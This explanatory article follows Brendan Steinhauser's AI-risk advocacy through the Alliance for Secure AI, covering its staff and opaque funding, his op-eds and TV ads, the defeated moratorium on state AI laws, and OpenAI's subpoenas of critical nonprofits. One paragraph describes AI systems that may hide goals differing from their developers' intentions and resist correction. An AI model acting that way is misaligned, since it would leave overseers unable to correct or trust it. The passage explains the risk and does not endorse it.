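# Brendan Steinhauser's op-eds, interviews and advertising campaigns on AI risk

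## Who Brendan Steinhauser is and what the Alliance for Secure AI does

Brendan Steinhauser is a Republican political strategist from Texas who helped organize the Tea Party protests of 2009. He now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington nonprofit that warns the public about advanced artificial intelligence. Since the Alliance opened in June 2025, he has written newspaper op-eds, given interviews to broadcasters and podcasts, and run advertisements, aiming some messages at conservatives and others at liberals. He has no background in engineering or AI research. He learned to persuade voters and pressure politicians by working on causes unrelated to computers.

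### From the Tea Party to AI

Most public detail about his career comes from *Meet the Team*, published by his own organization, The Alliance for Secure AI. He comes from Flatonia, Texas, studied government at the University of Texas, and earned a master's degree at the Institute of World Politics, a graduate school in Washington. He directed federal and state campaigns at FreedomWorks, a group that organized activists for lower taxes and smaller government, and the job took him to more than 40 states.

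He was also the lead organizer of the Taxpayer March on Washington of September 12, 2009, one of the events that turned scattered Tea Party protests into a national movement. The Alliance calls it the largest protest by limited-government activists in American history, but crowd estimates varied widely, so this is best treated as the organizer's own claim.

In 2012 Steinhauser and his wife Randan started Steinhauser Strategies, a public relations and political consulting firm. In 2014 he ran the re-election campaign of John Cornyn, the senior senator from Texas and a member of the Republican leadership in the Senate. Tea Party activists liked to challenge incumbents like Cornyn from the right, and Steinhauser was one of their organizers. He has also worked for House members, including Dan Crenshaw and Michael McCaul, and led advocacy campaigns on education and criminal justice.

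Steinhauser probably learned two techniques from this experience. Tea Party organizers look for a grievance that a party's voters already hold and get them to press it on their own politicians. Criminal justice reform required finding allies in the other party who agreed on one issue and perhaps on nothing else. He uses both techniques again in his work on AI.

That work seems to have begun in March 2024, when Steinhauser and Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, founded a super PAC called Americans for AI Safety. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. According to VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, Beall had just left Gladstone AI, a consulting firm he had co-founded. The super PAC opened on the same day that Gladstone published a report on catastrophic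 AI risks that the State Department had paid $250,000 for. Beall promised a national voter education campaign and said he planned to raise millions of dollars within weeks and months. He presented Steinhauser as the conservative half of a bipartisan venture, with a record of building coalitions across party lines.

Beall also told VentureBeat that a vast majority of Americans were concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The reporter wasn't sure, and suspected that many people were worried about deepfakes and election disinformation. Whether voters respond to the largest danger or the most immediate one has remained a question for Steinhauser's work ever since.

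It is unclear whether the super PAC ever received the expected millions. There are no known opinion pieces on AI under Steinhauser's name from before June 2025. Apart from the super PAC, the only sign of an early interest in AI is his seat on the board of the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit best known for polling Americans about AI. The Alliance does not say when he joined the board. According to the Daily Herald, he moved to the Alliance because he had seen how pervasive AI had become.

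### The Alliance, its staff and its money

The Alliance for Secure AI is the public name of Future Tech Insights Inc, a 501(c)(3) charity, to which Americans can make tax-deductible gifts. It has no connection with the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group for open-source security tools that NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* introduced in July 2026. Future Tech Insights' first tax year began on August 20, 2024, and Granted's *Future Tech Insights Inc*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, dates its tax exemption to 2025. The organization ran no campaigns in 2024. On its tax return for those four months, it reported only planning for 2025, setting up operations and beginning to look into hiring a team.

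The Alliance launched publicly in June 2025 with television advertisements and an open letter. The Petition Site's *Demand Transparency and Accountability in AI Now* summarizes the letter as a call for transparency, accountability and public engagement on issues ranging from the automation of office work to the protection of critical infrastructure. In *Shifting the Narrative*, a rather promotional profile in International Business Times, Steinhauser complained that companies were selling AI as a "miracle cure" while very few people asked what society might be giving up.

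The staff page lists ten people, and their backgrounds support the Alliance's claim to be bipartisan. Communications director Peyton Hornberger and social media manager Dylan Oliver both came from Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian youth organization. Anang Mittal, who directs the creative work, was head of digital for the Speaker of the House and creative director for the Republican leader Mitch McConnell. Press secretary Stephanie Justice worked for the Democratic National Committee, and senior policy manager Caleb Knapp worked for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Policy director Riki Parikh worked for two Democratic senators and at Meta, a company the Alliance has since attacked.

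Of the ten people listed, six work on press, video, design or social media, and two work on policy. None does technical research, so the Alliance's claims about what AI systems can do come from other people's findings and are as reliable as those findings. The Alliance also publishes *The Alliance AI Brief*, a weekly newsletter for policymakers and their staff.

Its program has four parts, which The Alliance for Secure AI's *Our Priorities* sets out:

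- Safety testing. The Alliance wants baseline standards for evaluating advanced models before and after release, and "meaningful human control" over consequential decisions.
- Liability. Companies should answer for foreseeable harms under clearer product liability rules, chatbots that deal with vulnerable users should have guardrails, and no AI system should count as a legal person.
- Jobs and the environment. Companies should be open about how AI affects employment, and policymakers should plan for the energy and other resources that data centers consume.
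- National security. The government should keep the most advanced American chips away from adversaries and close the loopholes through which restricted technology leaks out.

Most of this list is ordinary regulatory politics. It includes no pause or ban, and it could appeal to voters who worry about layoffs or China but have never thought about human extinction.

The Alliance's donors are not public. Its 2024 tax return, available on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit tax returns, shows that it took in $100,000 in contributions and one dollar of interest, spent $4,143, and ended the year with $95,858. Its five officers, including Steinhauser as chief executive, were unpaid and worked an average of one hour a week each. American law lets a charity of this type withhold its donors' names, and the word "restricted" appears in place of the contributor's name.

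One clue in the return is the organization's address, a suite on Howard Street in San Francisco that Open Philanthropy also published as its own mailing address. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that has long funded AI safety work. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Open Philanthropy's founders and many of its early employees sympathized with effective altruism, a utilitarian-leaning movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

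The names of two officers also suggest a link to the grantmaker. Jason Schukraft was president and treasurer in 2024, and Coefficient Giving's staff profile *Jason Schukraft* describes a program director of that name who has made grants on AI governance. The secretary was Molly Kovite, and *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research (2021)* (Romero, 2021) gives the same name for Open Philanthropy's new in-house counsel. Two uncommon names and a shared suite are unlikely to be a coincidence, so people from the grantmaker very probably helped set up the Alliance. No public source establishes who gave the $100,000.

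It also can't have been the last gift, because the launch advertising alone cost six figures, more than the organization had at the end of 2024, and there were ten salaries to pay as well. Siviq and Granted have no figures for 2025, the first year of substantial spending.

The source of the money may well affect Steinhauser's standing with the audience he wants, though it doesn't affect whether what he writes is true. If money from a technology fortune did fund a campaign telling conservatives to distrust technology billionaires, an opponent could draw a lot of attention to it.

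### What the warnings are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. A system that writes good code but cannot learn to run a business or plan an experiment is not AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual tasks. Both terms describe what a system can do, and neither implies consciousness or ill will.

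Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Engineers train a model by adjusting it repeatedly until its behavior scores well, rather than by writing its aims into code. This can leave the model with aims that differ from the intended ones, even though it behaves well in tests. Open Philanthropy describes the danger as AI pursuing "goals that no one gave them". Developers notice the difference in a weak system and retrain it, but a much more capable system might hide the difference or resist correction. The British government's AI Security Institute considers current training and control methods likely insufficient for future systems, and cites small-scale experiments that show early signs of AI undermining its intended objectives.

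Misuse is harm that people do with AI, such as a cyberattack, a bioweapon or mass surveillance. The system does what its user asks, so the fault lies with the user. The Alliance's section on national security is mostly about misuse by foreign governments that obtain American chips and use them for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The two dangers call for different remedies. Keeping chips out of China helps against Chinese misuse, but it doesn't stop an American company from losing control of its own system. If the fear of falling behind makes that company hurry, the race adds to the danger. Anyone who argues that the United States must build superintelligence first is assuming, usually without saying so, that whoever builds it will be able to control it.

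The Alliance also talks a good deal about job losses. When a company replaces its junior staff with software, nobody has lost control of anything or misused the software in the sense above, so job losses are a separate complaint with a different kind of evidence. They are also the complaint that appeals most to the American right.

### The division among conservatives

By the spring of 2025, Donald Trump's coalition was divided over AI. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) described an administration that favored deregulation and heavy investment to outpace China, while leaders of the MAGA movement, some of whom also made the administration's case, warned that AI could wipe out millions of jobs for young and working-class Americans.

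The case for developing AI quickly was partly philosophical and partly strategic. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026), technology investors and executives who had joined Trump's side argued that resisting regulation was inherently the conservative position, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, agreed. *MAGA meets the machine*, a column in the conservative outlet The Blaze, made the strategic case that abstaining from AI would achieve nothing. The columnist granted that the right had good reason to fear AI in the hands of "woke" companies and might well want to kill it off, but argued that China would build it regardless and that the left would claim the future for itself at home.

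Populists who had distrusted the technology companies for years opposed them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had published *The Tyranny of Big Tech* in 2021. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the "broligarchs" were so detested that they united the populist left and right. He and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson spent the year telling a story about AI that barely included loss of control. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* sums it up as Californian oligarchs releasing a product that will take Americans' jobs, stunt their children's minds and replace their religion.

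Bannon also made an electoral argument in The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, blaming fear of losing jobs to AI for much of Trump's drop in support among the youngest voters, whose approval of him had fallen 42 points in a year. Even if the drop is real, the figure doesn't show that AI caused it. Axios attributed some of manufacturing's troubles to tariffs.

Politico covered the quarrel most fully in September 2025, in "Trump loves AI, and the MAGA world is getting worried". According to Politico, as relayed by Raw Story's *'MAGA is getting worried'*, Trump's AI action plan that July had set off a backlash among some of the biggest names in the America First movement. Bannon compared the administration's approach to "summoning the demon". Futurism's *Friendly Fire* repeats his remark and also quotes Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from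 Georgia, objecting to "rapid AI expansion with little to no guardrails".

Politico described the Alliance as a bipartisan nonprofit with a "middle-ground" approach, and its policy positions fit that label fairly well. It backed export controls on chips, which suits people who want to beat China. It also opposed a moratorium proposed in Congress that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, a position that suits people who distrust the AI companies.

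Few others in AI safety were courting conservatives. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who spoke on AI risk at the National Conservatism conference in Washington that same month, wrote afterwards that most AI safety advocates lean left and had been ignoring possible allies on the right. He based this on his acquaintance with the movement, not a survey, but it is consistent with the movement's roots in effective altruism and helps explain why a former Tea Party organizer would be useful to it.

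Steinhauser went beyond the middle ground when he talked about the coalition. He told the Daily Herald that Trump was under pressure from a "small cabal of tech bros", whereas "MAGA is his base, and MAGA is not for this." That oversimplified the situation in 2025, when the president and many of his supporters plainly were for it. The balance shifted afterwards. Sacks announced in March 2026 that he was leaving his White House role, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that two months later more than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter asking him to have potentially dangerous AI systems vetted before companies release them.

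## June and July 2025: the first op-eds, the television ads and the fight over state AI laws

### Two op-eds

On June 21, 2025, the conservative opinion site Townhall published Steinhauser's op-ed *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*. He spent most of it connecting AI to things Townhall's readers already disliked. He began by naming people on the right who had joined the cause, including Hawley, Bannon, Carlson, Greene, Florida governor Ron DeSantis and Wisconsin senator Ron Johnson. Steinhauser wrote that conservatives had no excuse for inaction because they were in power.

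He then turned to the largest technology companies, which would put at least $300 billion into AI that year. He granted that the money might bring growth and jobs, but questioned whether conservatives could trust firms with "left-wing leanings" to build AI without oversight while wealth and power accumulated in San Francisco. He accused the companies of censoring social media and search results and of colluding with the Biden administration, and he treated these accusations as settled, as many of his readers would have. The accusations might justify distrusting the companies, but they don't establish whether the companies' AI is dangerous.

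He then warned that AGI could let Big Tech and Big Government work together to track people, punish "bad behavior" and silence dissent. He recalled the National Security Agency's spying scandal of 2013 and said AI could make the next one far worse. This is probably the best argument in the piece, though he didn't explain how AI would make surveillance worse. A government can already collect more calls and messages than its staff could ever review, and AI less advanced than AGI can review them.

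The last dangers Steinhauser described were foreign. He invoked Reagan's struggle with Soviet communism, then wrote that the Chinese Communist Party, rogue regimes and terrorists might use advanced AI to develop a new bioweapon that kills hundreds of millions of people, seize control of power and water systems, or launch crippling cyberattacks.

Early in the piece he called AI a "very real threat to humanity", but apart from a line about young people's careers, nearly everything he went on to describe was misuse or concentrated power. He mentioned superintelligence in only one sentence, wondering what Mark Zuckerberg wanted it for, and never raised loss of control. A reader could accept the whole argument and conclude that America should build the most powerful AI it can, as long as the right people run it.

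He didn't name a law, either. He asked what part federal and state policy should play but didn't answer, although the Senate was then considering the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Hawley, Johnson and Greene, all on his list of allies, opposed that proposal. The omission was odd, because he had spent years getting activists to call their senators.

Steinhauser wrote differently for general readers in the New York Daily News, under the headline "Even doctors and lawyers at risk from AI -- and so is humanity". He announced the Alliance in the piece, which places it around the June launch, and other papers reprinted it, including the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. He didn't mention Biden, censorship or Reagan. He started with AGI and its possible benefits, such as curing diseases and creating trillions of dollars in wealth, and then turned to the dangers for jobs, national security and "humanity's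 very existence".

He told general readers more plainly than he had told conservatives that AI might end the human race, but he still didn't explain how. His concrete examples were again of misuse: the technology that might cure cancer could also produce bioweapons, and software for managing energy could be used to attack the grid. For extinction, he relied on quotations from Stephen Hawking, who gave his warning in 2014, and Sam Altman, who said AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world". He introduced Altman's line with "more recently". Altman said it in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

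Steinhauser also claimed a "growing consensus" that AGI could arrive within two to five years. Some heads of AI companies made similar predictions in 2025, but researchers disagreed widely. Steinhauser himself gave a different estimate in *What Happens When AI Starts to Think for Itself*, an undated promotional article in The Village Voice, where he put AGI and superintelligence "within the next decade or two".

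In the same article, Steinhauser made the argument missing from his op-eds. He said that the companies were "not even close" to solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to understand and follow human goals. He also said that racing makes people cut corners, and that nobody should build AGI without knowing how to control it and shut it off. The writer supported him with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, claiming that 69 percent of machine learning researchers saw a chance of extinction or catastrophe. That looks like a mix-up, because 69 percent was the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

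### The moratorium and the case for state laws

The Townhall piece did not mention the moratorium, which the House had first put into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's tax and spending package, as a simple ban on state AI regulation. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law overrides state law in this way.

Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that let them pass the bill with 50 votes instead of the usual 60 but required every provision to have a direct effect on the budget. The ban as written didn't meet that requirement, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, made it a condition of funding. The Texas Tribune explained that a state could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if it gave up regulating AI for ten years.

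Split evenly, that comes to $10 million a state, which a large state could have refused without much difficulty. But the fund was new money for an existing broadband program, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that a loophole would put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk, and very few states could have turned that down.

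Texas had a lot to lose because Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a sweeping AI law. Steinhauser told the Tribune that states have a "compelling interest" in protecting their citizens and serve as laboratories, where legislators try out laws that Congress can later use as the basis for federal rules. He told Industry Insider — Texas that states must be free to prepare for an AI-enabled attack because local officials and first responders would have to deal with it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, had made much the same argument in a letter and called Cruz's provision "federal overreach".

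The laboratory argument works best for harms that stay inside a state. If Texas passes a badly designed law on deepfakes, Texans bear the consequences and other legislatures learn from the mistake. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because an AI system that escaped its developers wouldn't stay in the state with the weakest rules. A better reason for state laws against that danger is that a company may change its product everywhere to comply with one large state's law.

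The other conservatives objected to this. George P. Bush (2025), a former Texas land commissioner, wrote in *To beat China on AI, we must block mishmash of state rules*, a piece for the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, that he believed deeply in states' rights and trusted Texas more than Washington. But he made an exception for AI because it moves fast, matters to national security and crosses state lines. He argued that 50 states would pull its development in different directions. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, told the Tribune that a state-by-state system would slow America down in its race with China.

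In August, after the moratorium had failed, Townhall, which had published Steinhauser in June, ran *When Will Congress Support Trump's AI Agenda?* (2025), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the technology-friendly right. The foundation wanted Congress to revive the moratorium straight after the summer recess. It wrote that all 50 states had introduced AI bills in 2024 and that more than 75 of those bills had become law.

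The count is less alarming than it sounds, because a ban on AI-generated child pornography and a testing rule for the most advanced models both count as AI laws, but only the testing rule could slow an AI company down much. To show that the patchwork was stifling innovation, the foundation would have needed examples of laws that conflicted or were expensive for developers to follow.

Still, Bush was right that AI crosses state lines, and someone who fears superintelligence has even more reason than he does to want one national rule, but the moratorium didn't contain one. Mark Beall, Steinhauser's partner in the 2024 super PAC and by then at the AI Policy Network, made this objection to the Tribune. He said that if the federal government does nothing and also stops the states from acting, it has decided for them that innovation comes before everything else. Senator Cornyn, Steinhauser's old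 client, was worried about the new Texas law too, but he doubted that Congress could write a law that would keep up with the technology. If he was right, states that waited for a federal standard might have waited the moratorium's full ten years.

### The television spots

On June 30, with the Senate about to vote on the budget bill, the Alliance began a six-figure advertising campaign aimed at the Washington area. It made one spot for conservatives and another for liberals, and The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) described the clips in each.

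The conservative spot ran on Fox News and Newsmax. It opens with Cruz on his podcast, asking Elon Musk, "What are the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity?" Musk answers, "Likely 20 percent." Bannon then warns that when technology companies talk about productivity, they mean eliminating the people who now work for them.

In the liberal spot, which was for MSNBC and CNN, New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein predicts that AI will be the most disruptive thing ever to hit labor markets. Senator Bernie Sanders then tells viewers that the job they have today "ain't going to be here in 10 or 15 years."

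The ad used a past warning about the prospect of human annihilation from Cruz, who had spent weeks leading the push for the moratorium. It ran on channels that Republican staff and activists watch. The Alliance told the Tribune beforehand that it wanted to highlight past alarm about AI among conservatives, including Cruz. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* places Musk and Cruz with the right's technologists and Bannon with its populists, so Fox viewers heard warnings from both camps in one ad.

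The clip is weaker as evidence against Cruz. Asking a question didn't commit him to a position, and a senator can worry about killer robots and still prefer that Congress deal with them. None of the clips The Hill describes concerns state law. Musk's 20 percent is a guess made in conversation. It shows that a man who builds AI takes the danger seriously, but viewers couldn't tell how he arrived at the number or what exactly he thought the robots would do.

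Steinhauser's practice of telling each side something different could be called opportunistic. His general answer, in International Business Times, was that the Alliance talks to everyone, "left, right, center", because AI security is a bipartisan issue. He said he was reaching out to conservatives, liberal activists and ordinary families so that Congress would hear from someone besides the companies' lobbyists. The Hill reported that the ads were similarly meant to strengthen a "strange bedfellows" consensus that was already forming.

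This is a fair defense of the two ads. They don't contradict each other, and Bannon and Sanders make nearly the same complaint about jobs. The ads differ mostly in their messenger, as in any competent political campaign. The only real difference in content is that the ad aimed at conservatives also raised extinction, while the one aimed at liberals was only about work. That is a little surprising, because Steinhauser's op-eds had mostly kept extinction for general readers.

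The defense is less convincing for the Townhall piece. There he changed the reasons as well as the messenger, and it's hard to imagine the Alliance telling MSNBC's audience to fear AI because its makers lean left and colluded with Biden. The claim also fit poorly with the politics of summer 2025, when the companies Steinhauser called left-wing were allied with a Republican White House on the most important issue at the time, the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority for major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and that White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it.

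### The vote, and how much the ads had to do with it

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium at around 4:30 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, less than a day after the campaign began. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had offered the amendment with Cantwell, and EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) also lists Susan Collins, a Republican, as a sponsor. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the only vote to keep the provision came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement.

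The contest was closer than that margin suggests. Over the weekend Blackburn had agreed with Cruz on a weaker version, which according to Inside Privacy would have lasted five years and exempted certain state laws. She abandoned it on Monday night. Cruz then withdrew the compromise and voted against his own provision. The outcome was settled by then, which means many of the 99 votes don't show what senators thought of the provision itself.

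Most of the opposition was in place well before the ads ran. State legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. Hawley had promised on Bannon's podcast to strip it from the bill, Blackburn had written to the Senate majority leader, and Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also opposed it. Most of the Senate's 47 Democrats seemed to oppose it too, and all 47 together with those four Republicans would have made 51 votes, a majority. CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025) noted that Greene, in the House, had threatened to vote against the whole bill unless the provision was removed.

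Blackburn changed her mind on the day the ads started, but the reason she gave did not appear in them. She said in a statement reported by Government Technology that, with no federal protections in place, the language was unacceptable "to those who need these protections the most". She had been arguing about children's safety online and consumer privacy, while the ads were about killer robots and jobs. According to Axios (2025), other Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI rules or worried about their internet grants.

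Accounts of the defeat credit others. The law firm Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) credits state attorneys general, civil rights advocates and some Republican senators. According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, the people and groups Cruz blamed included China, California governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". He did not mention the Republican governors and legislators.

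The Alliance got the outcome it wanted, but the moratorium would very probably have failed without its ads. There is no sign that they changed a vote, and no public figures show how many people saw them. The Alliance may have added slightly to the pressure on the Senate, because the Tribune had reported its plans several days earlier and Senate offices could have read about them.

Soon after the moratorium's defeat, Route Fifty's *AI moratorium could return despite removal from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* (2025) reported experts' warnings that another attempt was likely and might succeed. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on July 4, but in December he issued an executive order on state AI laws.

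### The open letter

Later in July the Alliance addressed an open letter to Trump, Vice President JD Vance and the leaders of Congress. The administration was about to publish its AI Action Plan, and the Alliance wanted to make its recommendations first. It also posted the letter on The Petition Site, where the public could sign it, though the number of people who did is not known.

The letter is much more specific than the op-eds. The Alliance suggested that Fortune 500 companies report to the government which work they were automating or expected to automate. It backed the Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of American chips, and asked for ways to verify where exported chips end up. It also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and public money for protecting data centers, testing AI systems and researching alignment.

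Some of the evidence is thin. The Alliance cited a survey in which 41 percent of employers said they intended to lay off workers because of AI, then called the displacement of skilled workers "a reality". The letter doesn't name the survey, and the figure covers planned layoffs rather than actual ones.

The Alliance included loss of control among three dangers of an unrestrained arms race: people misusing AI, systems misaligned with the country's goals, and systems that "go rogue". But the only consequence it gave was that data and infrastructure would be open to cyberattack, so a reader new to the subject would have thought of a rogue AI as a kind of security breach.

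In June Steinhauser had asked conservatives whether they could trust Big Tech to develop AI safely without oversight. But in July the Alliance told Trump that the best path was for the companies to help set voluntary standards, overseen by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's office for testing AI. It expected this to do more good than any federal policy. It also said that the companies should pledge to accept audits and report safety incidents, and that the government should step in if one of them put Americans' futures at risk.

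With a strong CAISI, this isn't quite the same as trusting the companies, and a friendly tone made sense in a letter to a president who favored deregulation. But a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive, and the Alliance didn't say what CAISI could do about that. It also didn't mention state laws, the only binding rules it had spent June defending.

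## August to November 2025: technology companies as the opponent, and the broadcast and podcast interviews

In *AI Is the Issue of Our Time*, a September 20 op-ed, Steinhauser asked Americans to fight AI companies, though in July the Alliance had told Trump that these companies should help set the standards for their own products. The op-ed appeared on Townhall, the conservative site that had also published his June piece.

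He wrote that Big Tech had just committed $200 million to super PACs and other political groups to push officials into supporting AI "without safeguards". He then noted that OpenAI had subpoenaed documents from two small nonprofits that criticize it, The Midas Project and Encode. He cast the companies as Goliath and everyone else as David, and asked readers to support the nonprofits that monitor the industry, including his own.

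Steinhauser ended his June piece with a warning about foreign enemies who might take over America's power, water and transportation systems. In September he didn't mention China, and his only military concern was the Pentagon, which he said was building AI into deadly weapons. He also left out his earlier references to bioweapons, terrorists and Biden. His June complaint about left-wing companies became a vague line about how hard it had been to hold them accountable during the pandemic. He now told the same readers that AI was not a partisan issue.

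The new opponent suits the case for AI safety better than the old one, because an American company could lose control of its own system whatever China does. But Steinhauser didn't make this argument or mention superintelligence or loss of control. The harms he listed were lost jobs, AI weapons and teenagers looking to chatbots for emotional support. He told readers that the companies were rich and aggressive, but not why what they were building might be dangerous to everyone.

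### The $200 million and the polls

The $200 million figure is plausible but high. Most of it belongs to Leading the Future, a super PAC that said it had raised $100 million, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Tech Oversight's *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, adds two committees backed by Meta, one for California and one national, each with tens of millions of dollars pledged. Meta's national committee became public a few days after the op-ed, so Steinhauser can't have counted it. Without it, the total was probably between $120 million and $190 million. He may have taken the round number from press reports.

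He described the purpose of the money less fairly. Leading the Future wanted Congress, rather than the states, to regulate AI, which isn't the same as wanting no safeguards. The practical difference may be small, because a company can safely ask for federal rules while Congress isn't passing any.

Steinhauser was right about the imbalance, though. Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, planned to spend eight figures on advertising by the following spring, at least ten times what the Alliance spent on its six-figure launch campaign. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, but Steinhauser had little basis for criticizing that because the Alliance doesn't name its own. Donors on the safety side later put large sums into elections too.

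His polling claims are harder to check because he named no pollster. He wrote that overwhelming majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents didn't trust Big Tech's chief executives to act in people's interests, and that three-quarters of Americans thought Big Tech had too much power. He also claimed overwhelming support for safeguards on advanced AI. Gallup's polling supports that last claim. In spring 2025, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. The three-quarters figure resembles a 2024 Pew result, in which 78 percent said social media companies had too much power and influence in politics. If that was his source, he stretched it by applying it to Big Tech in general.

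Steinhauser concluded that his side already had "a mandate from the people", but polls like these don't establish one. They record what people say when asked about AI, and a voter who favors safety rules can still choose a candidate based on prices or immigration. He partly acknowledged this when he wrote that public opinion alone wouldn't scare off Silicon Valley.

The best-known people Steinhauser cited were Barack Obama and Steve Bannon, who he said agreed that advanced AI was "a threat to our way of life". That is accurate for Bannon, who in October signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. CBS News reported that the concerns behind the call ranged from economic obsolescence to human extinction. Obama didn't sign it. He had warned that AI would disrupt work, but he had also asked for a public discussion of how to maximize its benefits and limit its harms.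 Both men were worried about jobs, and Steinhauser presented this as agreement about a much larger threat.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI sent the subpoenas in its legal fight with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop it from restructuring into a more conventional business. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes how Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, learned of his subpoena on the evening of August 19, when his roommate texted that a man was at the door with legal documents. Johnston's group had produced The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on how the company had changed since its founding.

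Encode was hardly bigger. Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) covers Encode's accusation that OpenAI was trying to intimidate it. The law is SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made the accusation in a post on X on October 10, about three weeks after Steinhauser raised the matter in Townhall.

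By mid-October OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The recipients called the demands far too broad. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI wanted private messages about SB 53 and information about the groups' contacts and funders, especially Musk. OpenAI said it was preserving evidence for the Musk case. Krietzberg's *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (2025) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

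That explanation accounts for some of what OpenAI asked for. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, so it wasn't absurd to ask whether Musk was paying for its work. It's much harder to see what messages about a California safety bill had to do with his lawsuit. Whatever the motive, a subpoena costs OpenAI little to send but is expensive for a one-person nonprofit to answer. Steinhauser wrote that "dissent is unacceptable" to Silicon Valley and didn't give OpenAI's side.

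Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Encode's founder Sneha Revanur in 2026, describes a sheriff's deputy arriving with the subpoena while Calvin was having dinner with his wife. The story brought Encode more attention than it had ever had, so if OpenAI did want to silence the group, it failed. A group with fewer press contacts might have kept quiet.

The industry and its allies often claimed that autumn that people who warn about AI are really serving someone else, and OpenAI's questions about funders were one version of this charge. David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would suit it and hold back its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). The two heads of Leading the Future told Axios that they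 would expose misinformation from "ideological groups" that were undermining the country's ability to lead.

Steinhauser gave a partial answer in the Townhall piece. He counted "false accusations" among the things the industry spends money on, and called the Alliance a proud partner of Encode and The Midas Project. In October the Alliance criticized OpenAI's subpoenas again, this time in TechCrunch. These statements don't address who funds the Alliance.

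### The SANDBOX Act and harm to children

Ten days before the Townhall op-ed, Ted Cruz had introduced the SANDBOX Act. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules while officials watch. Under the bill, AI companies could ask for federal regulations to be changed or waived, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the agencies' decisions, and Congress would receive regular reports, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework* (2025).

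There is a reasonable case for this. Lawfare noted that many transportation rules assume a human is operating the vehicle, which makes little sense for a driverless truck. Cruz also argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) reported that he told the Senate a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that people using AI would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else. He was presumably distinguishing laws from the regulations that agencies write under them, but the distinction wouldn't mean much to a consumer whom a waived regulation used to protect.

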